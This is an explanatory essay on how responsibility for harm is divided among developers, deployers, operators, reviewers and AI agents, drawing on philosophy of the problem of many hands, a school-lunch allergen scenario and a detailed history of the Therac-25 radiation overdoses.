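# Assigning responsibility when harm passes through people and AI agents

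## The people in the chain and the kinds of responsibility

When an AI agent contributes to harming someone, it is often unclear which people should answer for the harm. Scholars of ethics, law and organisations studied this question before AI, in cases of oil spills, bank failures and faulty medical machines, where many people contributed to the harm and hardly anyone caused all of it. AI agents add more contributors, since one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and the staff of a third use the product. The agent itself is also a contributor, and it takes actions of its own, but nobody can sensibly punish it.

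An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. The tools may be a web browser, a company database, an ordering system or a payment account. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that people oversee such systems only in a limited or intermittent way. It opens with a 2025 case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as one where the human user keeps "goal autonomy"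 by deciding what to achieve, and the agent gets "solution autonomy". The agent can then choose the means, revise them as new information comes in, and enlist other AI systems to help.

### One output and the people it passes through

In an imagined case, a catering company supplies school lunches and uses an AI agent to plan them. The agent's goal is to keep each week's menus within budget. One week a sauce is out of stock, so the agent orders a cheaper one from another supplier and copies the old sauce's allergen entry into the new allergen sheet. The new sauce contains sesame. A dietitian approves the sheet. The meals arrive sealed from a central kitchen, a canteen assistant hands them out, and a pupil with a sesame allergy ends up in hospital.

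| Party | In the example | Can usually know | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | The model's general limits and known failures | Training and built-in safeguards |
| Product maker | The firm that sells the menu-planning agent | How the product uses the model, and with which tools | Default settings, tools, warnings to customers |
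| Deploying organisation | The catering company | What the work involves and who gets hurt if it goes wrong | Permissions, staffing, procedures, whether to use an agent at all |
| Operator | The planner who runs the agent | The instruction she gave and what her screen shows | The instruction; she can stop a run |
| Reviewer | The dietitian | Whatever reaches her for approval | Whether that output takes effect |
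| Person who acts on the output | The canteen assistant | The sheet in front of him | Often only whether to carry it out |
| Person harmed | The pupil | The harm, and little of what led to it | Almost nothing beforehand |

Reed and colleagues, writing about the upper half of this chain, conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of how the system works. The developer may know that its model sometimes fills a blank field by copying a neighbouring one, but it has never heard of the school. The caterer knows about sesame but not about the copying. Companies don't share this kind of knowledge when they keep it confidential, when they are unaware of the risk they have created, or when the risk arises only once one company's component is combined with another's. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these information gaps.

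*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that a company hosting a model can see an agent's calls to the model and the account behind them, but not what the agent then does in the world. The person affected by the agent's actions can see those actions but not the account, so neither the person nor the company can connect the actions to the account alone.

Other sources use the labels in the table differently, which causes confusion. Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the product maker and "user" for the deploying organisation. AI companies often use "operator" for a business that deploys their model, but here the operator is always the person who runs or supervises the system when the harm happens. One company can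 also fit more than one label. Under the coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, a platform whose own AI answers the public counts as that AI's deployer, and a provider that leaks what its users typed counts as the deployer of that processing.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart opened his account of the word "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* reproduces in part. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning that it was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Both meanings apply to the captain, but in the canteen case they apply to different parties, as a few more facts show. A month before the accident, a colleague warned the caterer's operations manager that the agent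 had twice carried over old allergen entries when it changed suppliers. The manager put off dealing with it until the school holidays. The caterer's managing director took up her post last week.

The canteen assistant caused the harm, along with several others. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) deliberately sets a low bar for causing a harm. A person need only be *a* cause, which means a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The substitution, the copied entry, the approval, the serving and the pupil's allergy make up such a set, and without the serving the rest would not be enough. The assistant is therefore a cause, but this alone does not show that the assistant is to blame. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people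 associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, provided everyone remembers that causing a harm is necessary for blame but far from sufficient. The distinction is logically right, but an angry parent or a newspaper may not remember it.

People usually use "having responsibilities" to mean having tasks, and in the example the dietitian's task was to check the sheet. Porter and colleagues propose that a task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. The dietitian's task was clear enough. But suppose her screen highlighted only changed entries, and the software treated the copied entry as unchanged. Then the task would not have been achievable with the support she had, at least for this error.

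The managing director is answerable, which means that the parents and the food inspector may properly require her to explain and justify what the company did. She speaks for the company because of her office, so having started only last week does not release her from answering, though it may well be a complete defence against blame.

A person is blameworthy if they deserve moral criticism for a wrong they could have known of and avoided. The operations manager is the most clearly blameworthy, because he had the warning and the authority to act on it. The product maker may also deserve some blame, depending on what its engineers knew about copied entries.

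Finally, the catering company is liable, meaning that a court can require it to pay. Under vicarious liability, an employer is commonly liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Liability can therefore fall on a party with no personal fault, often by design.

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book by Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, divides responsibility a little differently. It leaves out bare causation and adds responsibility as a virtue, meaning a readiness to take on obligations with judgement. The five senses above are enough for tracing a particular harm.

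### Looking back and looking forward

Some of these senses concern a past event, including who must explain it, who deserves criticism and who pays. A task mostly concerns what somebody must see to from now on. A person can have one kind of responsibility without the other. If the caterer dismisses its operations manager, he keeps the blame for the sesame but loses any duty to prevent the next mistake. That duty passes to a successor who did nothing wrong.

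An inquiry can try to identify lessons without blaming individuals. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 said in its 2004 report that it aimed to do this while giving a full account of events. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, finds the reasoning puzzling, since a full account would seem to include who decided what. In his view, an analysis that leaves out individuals is also a poor guide for later officials. One of the commission's chairs later gave a more practical reason for not assigning blame, which was that a list of bad actors would have torn the commission apart.

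Thompson's own proposal combines the two directions. Investigators examine a past failure chiefly to prevent future ones, and they separate defects in the organisation's structure from individual people's errors. The organisation then names specific people to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect the job, it will be clear whom to hold to account, even if the next disaster again has dozens of contributors. Singapore's government guidance on agents, published in January 2026, takes a somewhat similar approach. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), organisations must allocate clear responsibilities among developers, deployers, operators and end users. Allocating responsibility in advance settles who had a task, but as the dietitian's case shows, that person may still be unable to do it.

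### When a person deserves blame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. To be blamed, a party must also be a moral agent and have done something wrong. Philosophers disagree about much of this subject, including whether anyone acts freely.

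The AI agent itself is usually not held responsible because it is thought to lack moral agency. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, and that nobody can rightly blame it or hold it liable. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, which supports their legal claim. Their moral argument is that AI systems do not act voluntarily, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. This argument is open to doubt, since current models decline requests every day, and one would need a theory of choice to explain why declining does not count. But the conclusion is the dominant view, and there is also a practical reason for it that does not depend on this argument, which is that blaming the software compensates nobody and gives no manager a reason to behave differently.

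Causal contribution includes omissions. The operations manager did nothing, and his doing nothing was part of how the sesame reached the pupil.

Most excuses concern what a person knew. On Thompson's account, ignorance excuses someone only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so an executive who arranged not to hear about problems is not excused. He can also be responsible for a mistake he did not foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. What a person should have known also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it multiplied much faster than he had expected. Hardly anyone had dealt with such a thing at the time, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept that excuse now. As people gain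 experience with AI agents, they will presumably also stop accepting surprise at what an agent did as an excuse.

Control means that the person could have acted otherwise. Thompson observes that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their range of options. The proper reply is to ask what those options were. The operations manager could not rewrite the product, but he could have switched off automatic substitutions or told the dietitian to check every entry until the holidays.

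Lastly, the person must have done something wrong, either by breaching a duty or by failing to show the care that people owe one another. The planner who ran the agent that week meets several of the other conditions. She is a moral agent, her actions contributed to the harm, and she could have planned the menus by hand. But she did not do wrong merely by using the company's system as her employer had trained her to.

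These conditions also show why it takes less to make someone answerable than to make them blameworthy. To ask a person to explain their conduct, it is generally enough that they are capable of acting responsibly, they played some causal part in the harm, and there is reasonable suspicion of a wrong. They can then raise ignorance or compulsion in their reply. If nobody asks, they have no occasion to offer an excuse, and an observer has no way to tell the dietitian from the operations manager.

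### What it takes to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability, this process of asking and replying, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Researchers still use his definition. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A later account, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, uses "answerability" only for the first step, the duty to give reasons.

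The definition requires the actor to be under an obligation to a particular forum, so openness is not enough. The caterer could publish every log its agent produced and still have accounted to no one. The definition also requires that consequences be possible, because without that possibility the actor is merely handing over information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but are still effective at getting redress. A consequence can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Although accountability concerns past conduct, it also affects what people do beforehand, because those who expect questions adjust their behavior.

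Bovens had public institutions in mind, especially those of the European Union, so the definition needs some care when applied to a chain of companies. The caterer answers to several forums, including the inspector, the school and possibly a court. The model developer is two contracts away and may not answer to any forum that the parents can reach. The canteen assistant answers to his supervisor, who works down the corridor and can question him the same day.

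Bovens describes four strategies for a forum that must choose whom to call to account among many possible actors. It can call the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual according to what he or she contributed. He considers the individual strategy morally the most adequate, but notes how hard it is for outsiders to work out who contributed what. None of the four makes the person nearest the harm answer for it by default, and hardly anyone would defend a rule that did. Yet Porter and colleagues describe this outcome in cars, defence and healthcare, where the nearest human becomes what Madeleine Elish named a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The opposite failure, which is just as familiar, is the problem of many hands, in which a group is responsible but no member can reasonably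 be held responsible. The difficulty is to keep someone answerable without defaulting to the person nearest the harm.

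## Why many contributors can leave no one responsible

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in an article about government, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He pointed out that because many officials contribute to a policy in many different ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. For example, an adviser drafts a rule on welfare payments, a lawyer narrows it, a minister signs it and a clerk applies it. If the rule leaves a family without money for food, each of the four can blame the other three.

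People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone together. Thompson rejected both responses, and explained why most fully in later work. Punishing the person at the top is unfair if they could not have prevented the harm. His *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) also describes "taking responsibility" as a familiar ritual, after which the leader typically suffers few consequences and the search for anyone else responsible often stops. Similarly, Volkswagen's chief executive quickly resigned after the carmaker's emissions-cheating scandal in 2015, accepting responsibility while denying any wrongdoing, according to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*.

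Blaming the organisation as a whole is convenient, because an organisation can pay compensation and change its procedures. Thompson doesn't object to fining or condemning organisations, only to stopping there. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, so a clerk gets the same verdict as a minister who ignored a warning. Individuals still bear the consequences, because an organisation has nobody else to bear them.

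Thompson instead applies the ordinary tests of causation, knowledge and freedom to each person, and is much stricter about excuses. People in organisations commonly say "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true because organisations can replace people easily. But Thompson notes that if this excuses one person, it excuses each possible replacement too, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no other act been enough to produce that outcome. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Hardly any individual caused "the environmental damage from the oil spill", but investigators may well find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well.

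### When the group is responsible and no member is

Thompson's advice helps when responsible people exist but are hard to find. A worse case is when no individual is responsible. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart reserve the name "problem of many hands" for this case. In their definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome, but cannot reasonably hold any of its members morally responsible for it.

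On this definition, the problem is a gap in how responsibility is distributed. Whether the gap is morally troubling depends on the purpose of distributing responsibility. Giving somebody the task of fixing things may be enough if the aim is to prevent a repeat, but it leaves a gap in blame if the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve. The book describes a separate version of the problem for each of its five senses of responsibility, so one accident can leave a gap in blame but not in liability.

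*The Problem of Many Hands*, a page from a TU Delft course, gives an example with four people. A researcher studies a new fire-resistant material, a designer makes firefighters' suits from it, the director of the fire brigade hired the designer, and a cleaner washes the suits. The material turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and the cleaner dies. The course concludes that none of the four can be held responsible. That is correct only if each of them fails to meet at least one condition for blame, so the conditions are worth checking separately.

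Of the conditions for responsibility, knowledge is the easiest to lose when many people contribute. Suppose the researcher knew that the material breaks down in alkaline liquids, and the cleaner knew that the brigade's powder was alkaline. Neither fact is alarming by itself, and neither person had a reason to ask what the other knew. But if the brigade ran both the laboratory and the laundry, one could reasonably blame it for not connecting the two facts.

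Each contributor can similarly lack control. If the brigade would have withdrawn the suits only after the researcher, the designer and the director had all objected, none of them could have got the suits withdrawn alone, but the three could have together. This lack of control excuses each of them less than ignorance does, since each could at least have objected.

Wrongdoing can also disappear when we look at each person separately. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, discuss herders who share a pasture and ruin it by grazing too many animals. It is hard to find anything wrong with one herder bringing livestock to a pasture. Similarly, four teams in an engineering firm might each use up a little of the safety margin, all within the rules, and together leave none.

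Causation is less likely to fail for everyone, but it can under a strict test, on which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If two hunters shoot a bystander at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot was necessary, so by this test neither hunter caused the death. That result is absurd, which is one reason to prefer the looser test that made the canteen assistant a cause of the pupil's illness. Under that test, both shots count as causes. In practice, people may still be unable to trace the causes. Collins (2018), in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of the plastic floating in the North Pacific, where nobody can match a fragment to the shopper or factory it came from.

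The definition also requires that the group itself be responsible. Collins separates organisations that have their own procedure for making decisions, such as BP, from groups that merely share a goal, such as the fossil-fuel lobby, and from loose collections such as "affluent consumers". Van de Poel and his co-authors include some loose collections, but only if one could reasonably expect the members to organise themselves to prevent the harm. If one couldn't expect this of the researcher, designer, director and cleaner, then the death is a terrible accident and no problem of many hands arises. In the school-lunch case, contracts connect the model developer, the product maker and the caterer, but the three have no common procedure for making decisions. To call them responsible as a group, one has to argue that they should have coordinated.

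### Voids and fragmentation

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees use game theory to study who is responsible for an outcome when people's choices combine. They call a person responsible for an outcome if the person acted autonomously, contributed causally, and had a reasonable alternative that would have made contributing less likely. The alternative need not have guaranteed a better result. A responsibility void is an outcome for which nobody meets these conditions. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome.

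For a void, suppose a walker breaks her leg on a mountain and three volunteers set out separately to carry her down. The stretcher needs all three. They have no phone signal, they forgot to agree on a meeting place, and there are two equally likely huts. Two volunteers go to the north hut and one goes to the south hut, so the walker spends the night outside. Whichever hut a volunteer chose, there was only a one-in-four chance that both of the others would choose it too. No volunteer had an option that made failure less likely, so none of them is responsible for the failure to meet. (Braham and van Hees use two friends who go to different places, a station and a café.)

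The volunteers should have agreed on a hut before they left, so the result depends heavily on where the analysis starts. Braham and van Hees warn in their 2009 paper that the choice of which people and moves to include is not neutral. If the analysis starts an hour earlier, at the rescue base, the volunteers and their coordinator all had an easy way to make failure less likely, and the void disappears. Some apparent voids therefore come from looking only at the last few minutes before the harm.

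As an example of fragmentation, suppose a clinic's three-person panel is choosing a system to monitor patients. System A has weak data security and no alarm. System B has weak security but has an alarm, and System C has good security but no alarm. Each member votes for a different system, and the chair, who voted for A, breaks the tie in its favor. Later a thief steals patient records, and a patient dies because no alarm sounded.

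The member who voted for B is responsible for the weak security, because a vote for C would have made C win, but not for the missing alarm, because B was the only system with one. The member who voted for C is responsible for the missing alarm but not for the weak security. The chair is responsible for both. This example has the same structure as Braham and van Hees's own, which is about a hiring committee. Their test does not determine whether a vote was wrong, so the member who voted for B might be responsible for the weak security without deserving blame for it.

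Braham and van Hees prove that no design avoids both voids and fragmentation unless it has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any outcome regardless of what the others do. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because a void after a disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak would let culpable managers escape responsibility. But with fragmentation, the clinic's panel can argue indefinitely about whether the alarm mattered more than the security. The theorem shows only that some possible combination of choices produces a void or fragmentation, and many actual combinations may produce neither.

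### How rare are voids?

Braham and van Hees think responsibility voids are rare in committees. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) recounts the best-known candidate, which comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A three-member committee in an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to finance new safety measures. Suppose it votes separately on three questions and cuts pay if a majority says yes to each.

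| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the measures work? | Is the cut bearable? | Favours the cut overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the rule imposes it |

The committee makes the cut even though every member opposes it. Pettit concludes that no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have stopped the cut by voting no on another question, against his or her honest opinion. On their view, no one is responsible only if we assume that voting this way is morally wrong. This seems fine for a pay dispute, but it is less convincing for a safety reviewer whose job is to answer one technical question truthfully. If she may not change her answer to get the result she wants, then once again no one is responsible.

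They also describe voids that come from mistaken beliefs, where everyone has good reason to rule out what then happens. They consider the necessary conditions too peculiar to worry about in committees, but admit that neither of these reassurances is very convincing elsewhere. The conditions are not hard to imagine in a chain of companies. The product maker has good reason to believe that a dietitian checks every allergen entry, the dietitian has good reason to believe that the software highlights every change, and both are wrong.

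Having people decide in order sometimes removes a responsibility void. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a dance team of one woman and two men. The woman and one of the men must wear the same colour at the opening ceremony. The three dancers choose costumes independently, pick three different colours and face disqualification. Jiang and Naumov hold a person responsible only if some action of theirs would have guaranteed a different outcome, which is a stricter test than Braham and van Hees use. No dancer had such an action, so none is responsible. But if the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team fails.

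Having people decide one after another therefore fills the gap by making the last person responsible. This is fair to the dancer because, in the model, she sees what the others chose. A dietitian who approves an allergen sheet also decides late in the sequence, but sees only what her screen highlights.

Even in the model, having people decide in order doesn't always make someone responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, whoever decided first, so neither is responsible under the strict test. Under Braham and van Hees's looser test, both would be responsible, since each could have avoided contributing to the execution. The looser test gives the more sensible answer here, because under the strict one the board and the governor could each cite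 the other's refusal as an excuse for their own.

### Four ways that computers hide responsibility

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried about cases where people are to blame but nobody steps forward to answer for the harm. In 1996 she argued that computers were weakening accountability by raising four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the four barriers for machine learning.

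When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. Often nobody at a software company is in charge of every development decision. Separate teams write separate parts, the parts depend on other companies' software, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds more contributors, because a firm may build on a model that another company trained and that is itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

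Treating software errors as inevitable "bugs" obscures whether anyone was at fault for the harm they cause. What counts as inevitable changes over time, and once programmers have a tool that catches a certain error, failing to use it looks negligent. Machine learning has partly reversed this by making errors seem inevitable again, since its errors really are statistical. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% expected accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can say that they expected some errors, and if it does much worse, they can call that a bug. In both cases, somebody decided that the tool was good enough to use on patients and can be asked to explain that decision.

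A computer becomes a scapegoat when it takes over a task from a person in a responsible position. People then blame the computer as they would have blamed the person. Having found one explanation, they tend to underestimate the part other people played. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which played a causal role but had no intentions.

Ownership without liability works differently, because a company can avoid answering for harm even when everyone knows exactly who was at fault. Software companies own their products and profit from them, but they disclaim responsibility for harm in the terms that customers click to accept.

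Better records would help with the problem of many hands, and often with bugs, but not with a true void. A complete record of the volunteers' walk to the huts would only confirm that none of them had a better option once they had set out.

### Davis's case against the excuse

In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (2010), the philosopher Michael Davis says that writers on technology give up on responsibility far too easily. He discusses seven arguments that technology or organisations make it impossible to hold engineers responsible, and calls them all fallacious. The arguments appeal to many hands, many causes, replaceability, institutional constraint, individual helplessness, individual ignorance and the neutrality of technology. Davis thinks they all wrongly assume that the facts of a situation settle who is responsible, when people can also *take* responsibility.

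He replies that the problem of many hands is a lack of information, and that it mostly troubles outsiders. A committee member knows how she voted, even if the public doesn't. She can also take responsibility without knowing how much her vote mattered, as President Truman did when he said "The buck stops here". The point about votes is good, but it doesn't help people who didn't know their work contributed to a harm. The Truman example is weaker because it is close to the ritual that Thompson distrusts, and its value depends on what the leader does next.

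Davis replies that an engineer who doesn't know what she is working on has a duty to find out. If she could not have foreseen the harm, she is not to blame for it, but she still has a duty to help explain what happened and prevent it from happening again. He uses the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed several patients, to argue that engineers can accept this duty before anyone knows who was at fault.

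Davis's abstract also lists an argument from "blind forces". None of the seven has that name, but two come close because they treat the organisation or the market as a force that leaves engineers no choice. Davis replies to the engineer who cites her organisation that she did have a choice, though an unattractive one, which is much like Thompson's reply to officials. She can refuse or resign, and under an American engineering code of 1912, engineers were already supposed to leave enterprises of questionable character. Companies also hire engineers for their judgement, which would be pointless if engineers had only one option.

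Davis concedes that one engineer cannot make her company adopt a costly sustainable practice if its competitors don't, and that this argument is sound for many decisions so long as engineers cannot coordinate. He answers that the profession can set a standard that binds every company at once. But van de Poel and his co-authors define almost exactly this kind of case, in which the profession could have acted and no single engineer could.

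So Davis doesn't refute the definition. He shows that individuals can take on the duty to explain, investigate and repair, which can close gaps in those kinds of responsibility. It can't close a gap in blameworthiness, because volunteering to investigate an accident doesn't make an engineer to blame for it. Davis largely accepts this, and asks why blame should matter more than fixing the machine. That is a fair question for engineers, but a bereaved family may also want to know whether anybody did wrong. His solution also needs a profession whose members have accepted such duties. That is a problem for the programmers he mentions who call themselves artists rather than engineers, and for a canteen assistant, who has no engineering code to follow.

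Davis does refute the use of many hands as an excuse. Under the definition, one has to show that each person fails some condition of responsibility, and pointing out that many people were involved doesn't show this. The school-lunch case doesn't meet this definition. It has at least seven parties and an AI agent, but the operations manager had a warning and the authority to act on it, so there is no gap in blame. There might be a gap if the manager hadn't been warned.

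### Whether one person's blame reduces another's

Davis argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink just because others share it. He rejects the common way of talking about blame as a fixed quantity, where more for the manager means less for everybody else. Splitting a bill for damages reduces what each person pays, but it may not reduce the blame each deserves or the duty to explain one's own part. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, similarly holds that one official can be more responsible than another without the difference corresponding to shares of compensation.

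Jiang and Naumov borrow an example that makes this plausible. Two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do it. Each factory could have saved the fish by stopping, so each is responsible for their death. If blame were a fixed quantity, each would deserve half of it. In a case that needed a hundred polluters, each would deserve only a hundredth, so a wrongdoer could avoid nearly all blame by finding enough accomplices.

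Blame can also add up to less than the harm seems to call for. Thompson concedes that after a great oil spill or a financial crisis, we can blame everyone who made a mistake as much as they deserve, and the damage will still seem out of proportion to the total blame. Da Silva mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible case. This can happen because blame depends on what a person did and could have known, whereas the size of a disaster also depends on other people and on luck. This is a reason to be cautious about numerical measures of responsibility, which may measure causal contribution but not blame.

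One person's wrongdoing can still lessen another's blame by changing what the other person knew or could do. The operations manager never passed on the warning about copied allergen entries, and this reduces the dietitian's blame because it left her with no reason to distrust the sheet. If he had told her and she had still approved the sheet without checking it, she would deserve more blame, but his failure to switch off automatic substitutions would be no easier to excuse.

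## How the Therac-25 overdoses were allowed to continue

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, pieced together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

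Software errors could cause a patient to receive about a hundred times the prescribed dose. The overdoses continued for nineteen months because of what the manufacturer, the hospitals and the regulators told one another.

### From a typing mistake to an overdose

The machine had two modes. In electron mode, it fired a beam of electrons at tumours near the surface of the body, and magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. In X-ray mode, for deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much energy that X-ray mode needed a beam about 100 times as strong. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The main danger was that the machine would fire the stronger beam without the X-ray equipment in place.

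On 21 March 1986, a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment, a dose of 180 rads (units of absorbed radiation) to his back. The operator sat at a terminal outside the shielded treatment room. She typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most of her patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries, which were right. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready.

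The settings on the screen no longer matched the settings inside the machine. The program ran several tasks at once, which passed information through shared variables, places in memory that more than one task can read or change. One shared variable held the mode and energy in two halves. One task used the first half to position the turntable, and another used the second half to set the beam. A different variable was meant to show that the operator had finished entering data, but it showed only that her cursor had reached the bottom of the screen at some point.

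When the operator first entered "x", the program chose the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. Because of a coding error, it checked for corrections only during the first of several short delays in that time. The operator reached the bottom of the screen, went back up, changed the letter and returned to the bottom within the eight seconds. The turntable task registered her correction and moved the electron equipment into place, but the beam task kept the X-ray settings. The program did not check whether the turntable position matched the beam settings.

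The operator pressed the key to turn the beam on. The machine stopped, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. A sheet on the side of the machine explained the number only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed a dose of only 6 units, out of the 202 she had requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again.

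The first exposure felt to the patient as though someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit him. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the intercom was broken and someone had left the video monitor unplugged. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. Later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. He died five months later.

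### Six overdoses and no shared file

This was the fourth overdose. AECL had heard about each of the earlier injuries in some form and had given each hospital a reason to keep trusting the machine.

| Date | Hospital | Harm to the patient | AECL's response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
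| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Blamed a faulty switch and modified it |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Skin ulcer and chronic pain, later relieved by surgery | Wrote that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Paralysis; died after five months | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
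| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Brain damage; died after three weeks | Reproduced the fault after the hospital explained how |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Died in April of complications from the overdose | Found a second software error |

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the switch failure they blamed for the Hamilton overdose. The company admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that it could not be sure of the cause. It still told hospitals that its modifications had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. When it wrote to American hospitals asking them to check the turntable by eye, it did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

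That number then affected how the staff at Yakima reasoned about their own patient. She had a striped burn on her hip, and they looked hard for the cause. They considered her chemotherapy and, after learning that she slept with a heating pad, X-rayed it to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They did not seriously suspect the Therac-25 because, as the hospital's physicist later explained, AECL had just modified it and announced the enormous improvement. AECL also assured them in February 1986 that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage".

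The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, says that AECL staff told him in March 1986 that they knew of no overdoses. By then AECL knew about Hamilton and had the letter from Yakima. The Kennestone patient had also sued, and Leveson and Turner conclude that some administrators must have known about her case since November 1985. AECL apparently had no procedure for following up such reports, so some of its staff may not have known about them. But this is a weak excuse for the company, which could have set one up. Each hospital investigated its own injury as though it were the first.

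### What each party knew and could have changed

AECL's designers could probably have prevented the deaths by keeping hardware interlocks, devices that physically stop a machine from running in a dangerous state. The Therac-20, an earlier model, had interlocks and protective circuits that worked independently of its computer. For the Therac-25, AECL used software for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware.

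Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, later found the Tyler software error in his Therac-20 as well. The error had killed two patients in Texas, but on his machine it only blew fuses. This happened whenever a new class of students started using the machine, because they made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994) describes a similar result at Yakima. After AECL had finally fitted a hardware monitor to the machine there, the hospital's physicist and an AECL representative reloaded the old software and disconnected the safety mechanisms one by one, and the monitor still shut the machine down.

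AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the assumption that testing had reduced them, when it could have shown how much now depended on the software. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification. The figure seems to have covered only hardware failures, which made it almost irrelevant to the actual danger.

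One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from code for an earlier machine. He left AECL in 1986, and when lawyers in one lawsuit questioned AECL employees, they could give no information about his education or experience. The lawyers also tried to question him, but the parties settled first. He could presumably have written safer code, but AECL chose to make that code the main protection for patients, and it could have paid someone else to test each part properly.

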